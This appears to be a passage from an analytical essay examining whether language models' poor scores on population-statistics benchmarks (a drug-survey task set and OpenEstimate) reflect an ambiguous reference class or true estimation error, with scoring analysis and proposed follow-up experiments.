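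In general, if every estimate is *r* times the American rate and the guess of 0% is the closer one, the score is 100 × (1 − |*r* − 1|), or zero if that is negative. A model that answers for a class with double the American rate therefore scores zero. The next table applies this rule to one question about smoking. The correct answer is 12.4%, the 2025 figure for cigarettes from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. An earlier edition of that survey is among the ten datasets.

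| Class for which the answer is exactly right | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| World, aged 15 and over, cigarettes, 2024 | 13.8% | 89 |
| US adults, cigarettes, 2015, household survey | 15.1% | 78 |
| US adults, cigarettes, 2025, household survey | 9.1% | 73 |
| World, aged 15 and over, any tobacco, 2024 | 19.5% | 43 |
| World, aged 15 and over, any tobacco, 2015 | 23.5% | 10 |

So a perfect answer about world tobacco use would score about the same as the best open models' average. The third row shows that naming the country and the year wouldn't be enough, because the two American surveys give different rates.

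None of this shows that the models assumed another country. The marijuana question doesn't name one, but Plečko and colleagues print only a few of their questions and keep the full set in the project's code, so we can't tell from this example how common the omission is. Their opening example, which asks for the sex of a computer science graduate, does specify the United States. In a later example that names no country, a 45-year-old woman gives her body mass index, says she doesn't smoke and asks how likely she is to have diabetes. She is asking because she is always tired, but she doesn't mention that in her question. Even an accurate American figure for her age and weight would therefore describe women who are, on average, less likely to have diabetes than she is.

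### Errors that a different class can't explain

Nine of the tasks ask about conditions such as asthma, stroke and high blood pressure by US state. Their questions have to name a state, so a model's errors on them can't come from answering for another country. These nine are the only single-characteristic tasks from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a federal telephone survey, which wasn't among the four datasets on which models did best (arrests, census data, degrees and occupations). Naming a place evidently didn't make the questions easy. The comparison is rough, though, because the datasets cover different subjects. Most people arrested for violent crimes are men in nearly every country, so a model could score well on arrests by sex even if it answered for the wrong country.

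Asking for a probability instead of asking directly also nearly doubled the best averages. A change of reference class probably doesn't explain this, since neither wording in the marijuana example names a country. A more likely explanation is that the direct question prompts a guess about one person, and "no" is the best guess if fewer than half of 16-year-olds have used marijuana.

The scoring method itself causes some low scores. If 1% of people in every group have used cocaine, for example, no available answer can score above zero. The correct band, 0–5%, counts as 2.5%, which is further from 1% than a flat guess of 0% is, so a model that chooses it scores zero. The 0% option also scores zero because it only matches the flat guess.

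Common outcomes can be nearly as hard. If 48% of every group had tried marijuana, a guess of 50% would miss by only two points, and an estimate of 45%, which misses by three, would score zero. This may help explain why marijuana accounts for eight of the 11 tasks on which Plečko and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after it had scored zero. Even with web search, it scored zero on all 11 again. Search would help little if a question didn't name the country, but it would also fail if no website gave the rate for, say, black women with a degree.

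A different country is a more plausible explanation for two of the other three tasks, which concern health insurance. A model estimating for a country with universal coverage would answer about 100%. The simple guess is also 100%, because most Americans have insurance, so the model would score close to zero.

Plečko and colleagues also trained two small models further on 2,500 short life stories, which another model had written about people sampled from the drug survey. If the models had been describing the wrong population, the stories might have moved them to the right one, as training on 2022 answers moved Llama 2's answers towards that year. When asked for probabilities, Llama 3 improved on six of the ten drug and alcohol tasks with one characteristic, and Mistral on three. On the 33 tasks with more characteristics, both models scored zero before and after. These results are only weak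 evidence against class mismatch, because a model would have to tally thousands of invented lives to learn a percentage from them, and the sample story in the paper doesn't mention a country either.

An earlier paper, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), compared models' probabilities with US Census data. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary, *Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, the multiple-choice probabilities of 17 models separated people with and without an outcome well but were badly calibrated. Models without instruction training consistently overestimated uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no outcome means giving probabilities too close to 50%. No single population would explain this error, because every outcome that is rare in the US would have to be more common in that population, and every common outcome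 rarer.

### Estimates worth five data points

Renda and colleagues made memorised answers unlikely by combining conditions at random. One of their statistics is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some level. Models answered with a probability distribution, which for an average usually meant a best estimate and a standard deviation to express uncertainty.

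To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the model's estimates with estimates calculated from a few records, such as five patients, drawn at random from the same data. They concluded that overall, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one calculated from five records, but the results differed greatly between subject areas. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true value than the estimate from the records did.

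| Data | Statistics | Closer than 5 records | Closer than 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor (pay) | 43 | 37.0% | 8.7% |
| PitchBook (company finance) | 61 | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| NHANES (health) | 74 | 74.3% | 37.8% |

The PitchBook row looks odd, since an estimate from 30 companies should be harder to beat than one from five. A likely reason is that a few companies raise enormous sums. Suppose one company in a hundred has raised $1 billion and the others $1 million each, so the average is about $11 million. A random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including no billion-dollar company, and then gives an estimate of $1 million. Any answer between $1 million and $21 million would be closer. A model's estimate can therefore be "worth 30 records" even if it reflects little knowledge of company finance.

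The records automatically come from the right reference class, as does the American average in the other benchmark. Five companies from PitchBook show roughly how much PitchBook companies raise, but a model given only the word "companies" has to guess which companies are included.

The models' distributions were also too narrow. If they had been normal and well calibrated, about 95% of true values would have fallen within two standard deviations of the estimate. Even for the best models, two standard deviations covered only a little over 80% of true values in the health and pay data, and it took three to cover that share in the company finance data. The true value fell in the lowest quarter of each model's distributions more than a quarter of the time, which means that all the models tended to overestimate.

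Some of this error may lie in the true values. Renda and colleagues kept a combination of conditions only if its average differed from the overall one by at least 5% and by more than one standard error. A group that didn't really differ would pass the standard-error test about 32% of the time by chance. The 5% rule removes some of these groups, but the selection still favours those whose samples happened to be unusual. A model would then lose accuracy for sensibly predicting a value nearer the overall average.

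### Which companies the question means

One of the statistics in *OpenEstimate* is the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. The true value comes from PitchBook, a commercial database. The researchers obtained it through WRDS, a Wharton service, whose *New PitchBook Data* lists companies backed by private equity, venture capital and other private investors, along with mergers and acquisitions. PitchBook probably doesn't include a business such as a family bakery with 12 employees and a bank loan.

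The difference could be large. If 20 of 1,000 companies are in the database and have raised $10 million each, while the rest have raised nothing, the average is $10 million for the database and $0.2 million for all companies. "The database" could also mean several things, since WRDS's *PitchBook* describes separate files for different regions and types of deal.

Renda and colleagues print their prompts with a blank where the description of the statistic goes. The text around the blank names no database, country or year. The instructions for health and pay describe the assistant only as able to answer questions about human health or the labour market, and the one for company finance mentions no subject. The prompt therefore told a model that "companies" meant PitchBook companies only if the researchers wrote that in the blank. In the paper's examples, the descriptions of the health statistics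 specify American adults, but the description of the company statistic doesn't name the database.

If the models did have all companies in mind, their estimates should have been too low, so this mismatch can't explain why they overestimated. It could explain why, for company finance, true values also fell in the top quarter of the models' distributions too often, which was not the usual pattern. Some models may have been thinking of ordinary businesses on some questions and of famous start-ups on others.

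The statistic may also have been unclear. The standard prompt asks for a mean, but two alternative prompts include a reminder about units that gives about $3.5 million as the amount "the typical company" has raised. Because the sums are so uneven, the typical company has raised far less than the mean. The reminder also shows the model a specific number just before it answers.

For pay, a mismatch in reference class could cause overestimates. The true values come from job advertisements on Glassdoor, and the prompt template gives no date. If pay had risen by 4% a year and the advertisements were five years old, a model that gave today's salaries correctly would be 22% too high compared with the advertisements. Advertised jobs may also pay differently from the jobs people already hold.

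This explanation is less plausible for errors on the health statistics. If the prompts named American adults, as the paper's examples do, they left mainly the year and the exact definitions unstated. The data are from 2017–2018, and the average weight of American adults with diabetes is unlikely to have changed enough since then to explain large errors. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, also made errors unrelated to the reference class, confusing units so badly that the researchers left it out of most of their analysis.

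### Asking the same questions again

Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the method for inferring a class to the benchmarks' questions. They would start from the prompts the models received, not the examples in the papers, and record which already name the country, year, definition and source. The candidate classes could include earlier years of the same survey and comparable surveys from other countries, since both have known true values. A version of a question that states the class might read, "In the 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, what percentage of 16-year-olds in the United States had ever used marijuana?" The researchers would then score the original answers against the true values for every candidate, using the held-out rule.

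For company finance, the versions of the question that state a reference class should include both "companies in the PitchBook database" and "all companies, including those that have never raised money from investors". If the original answers match those for the second version, the models were estimating for all companies.

The table shows how to read the results for a set of questions whose original answers were far from the benchmark's true values.

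| With the benchmark's class stated | Original answers fit another class on held-out questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Class mismatch |
| Accurate | No | A default number, a blend of classes or a class missing from the list |
| Inaccurate | Yes | Class mismatch, and the model doesn't know the right figure either |
| Inaccurate | No | Estimation error |

A more specific question might also help a model recall a published figure, so the experiment needs a control. The nine tasks by US state can serve as one, because adding "in the United States" to them adds almost no information. Suppose stating the country cuts the average error by five points on questions that didn't name one, and by one point on the state questions. About four of the five points would then be due to specifying the reference class. The survey and the year should be named in a separate step,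 since they add information even to the state questions.

The random combinations in *OpenEstimate* help with the same problem, because a model told "NHANES 2017–2018" is unlikely to have memorized the average weight of people who meet three arbitrary conditions. The two benchmarks use different editions of that survey, 2017–2018 and 2021–2023, so researchers already have true values for two periods.

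An easier first step would be to read the explanations that models gave in *OpenEstimate*. The prompts told them to list what they knew about the statistic and justify their estimates. A model may have written that it was thinking of venture-backed companies, though that class would still be only a candidate for the one behind its estimate.

The experiment should also use newer models, because those in both benchmarks date from spring 2025 or earlier and the best models of late 2026 are much more capable. Newer models might know the American figures better, infer the reference class from small hints, or ask which country the user means, and each would change the results differently.

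A small test with more recent results has the same gap. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know* graded models' answers about bird classification against one official list, which the models didn't know about. Ornithologists regularly split and merge species, so the correct count depends on the list and its edition. But on any list, a genus can't contain more species than its family. A follow-up with 54 questions and six models, *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026), found that some models' estimates were inconsistent regardless of how close they were to the true values.

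Similar checks would work for surveys. In any given country and year, the share of 16-year-olds who have ever used marijuana can't be lower than the share who used it last month. A model that gives a lower figure for "ever" than for "last month" has misestimated at least one of them, unless it switched reference classes between the questions. Stating the same class in both questions would rule out a switch.
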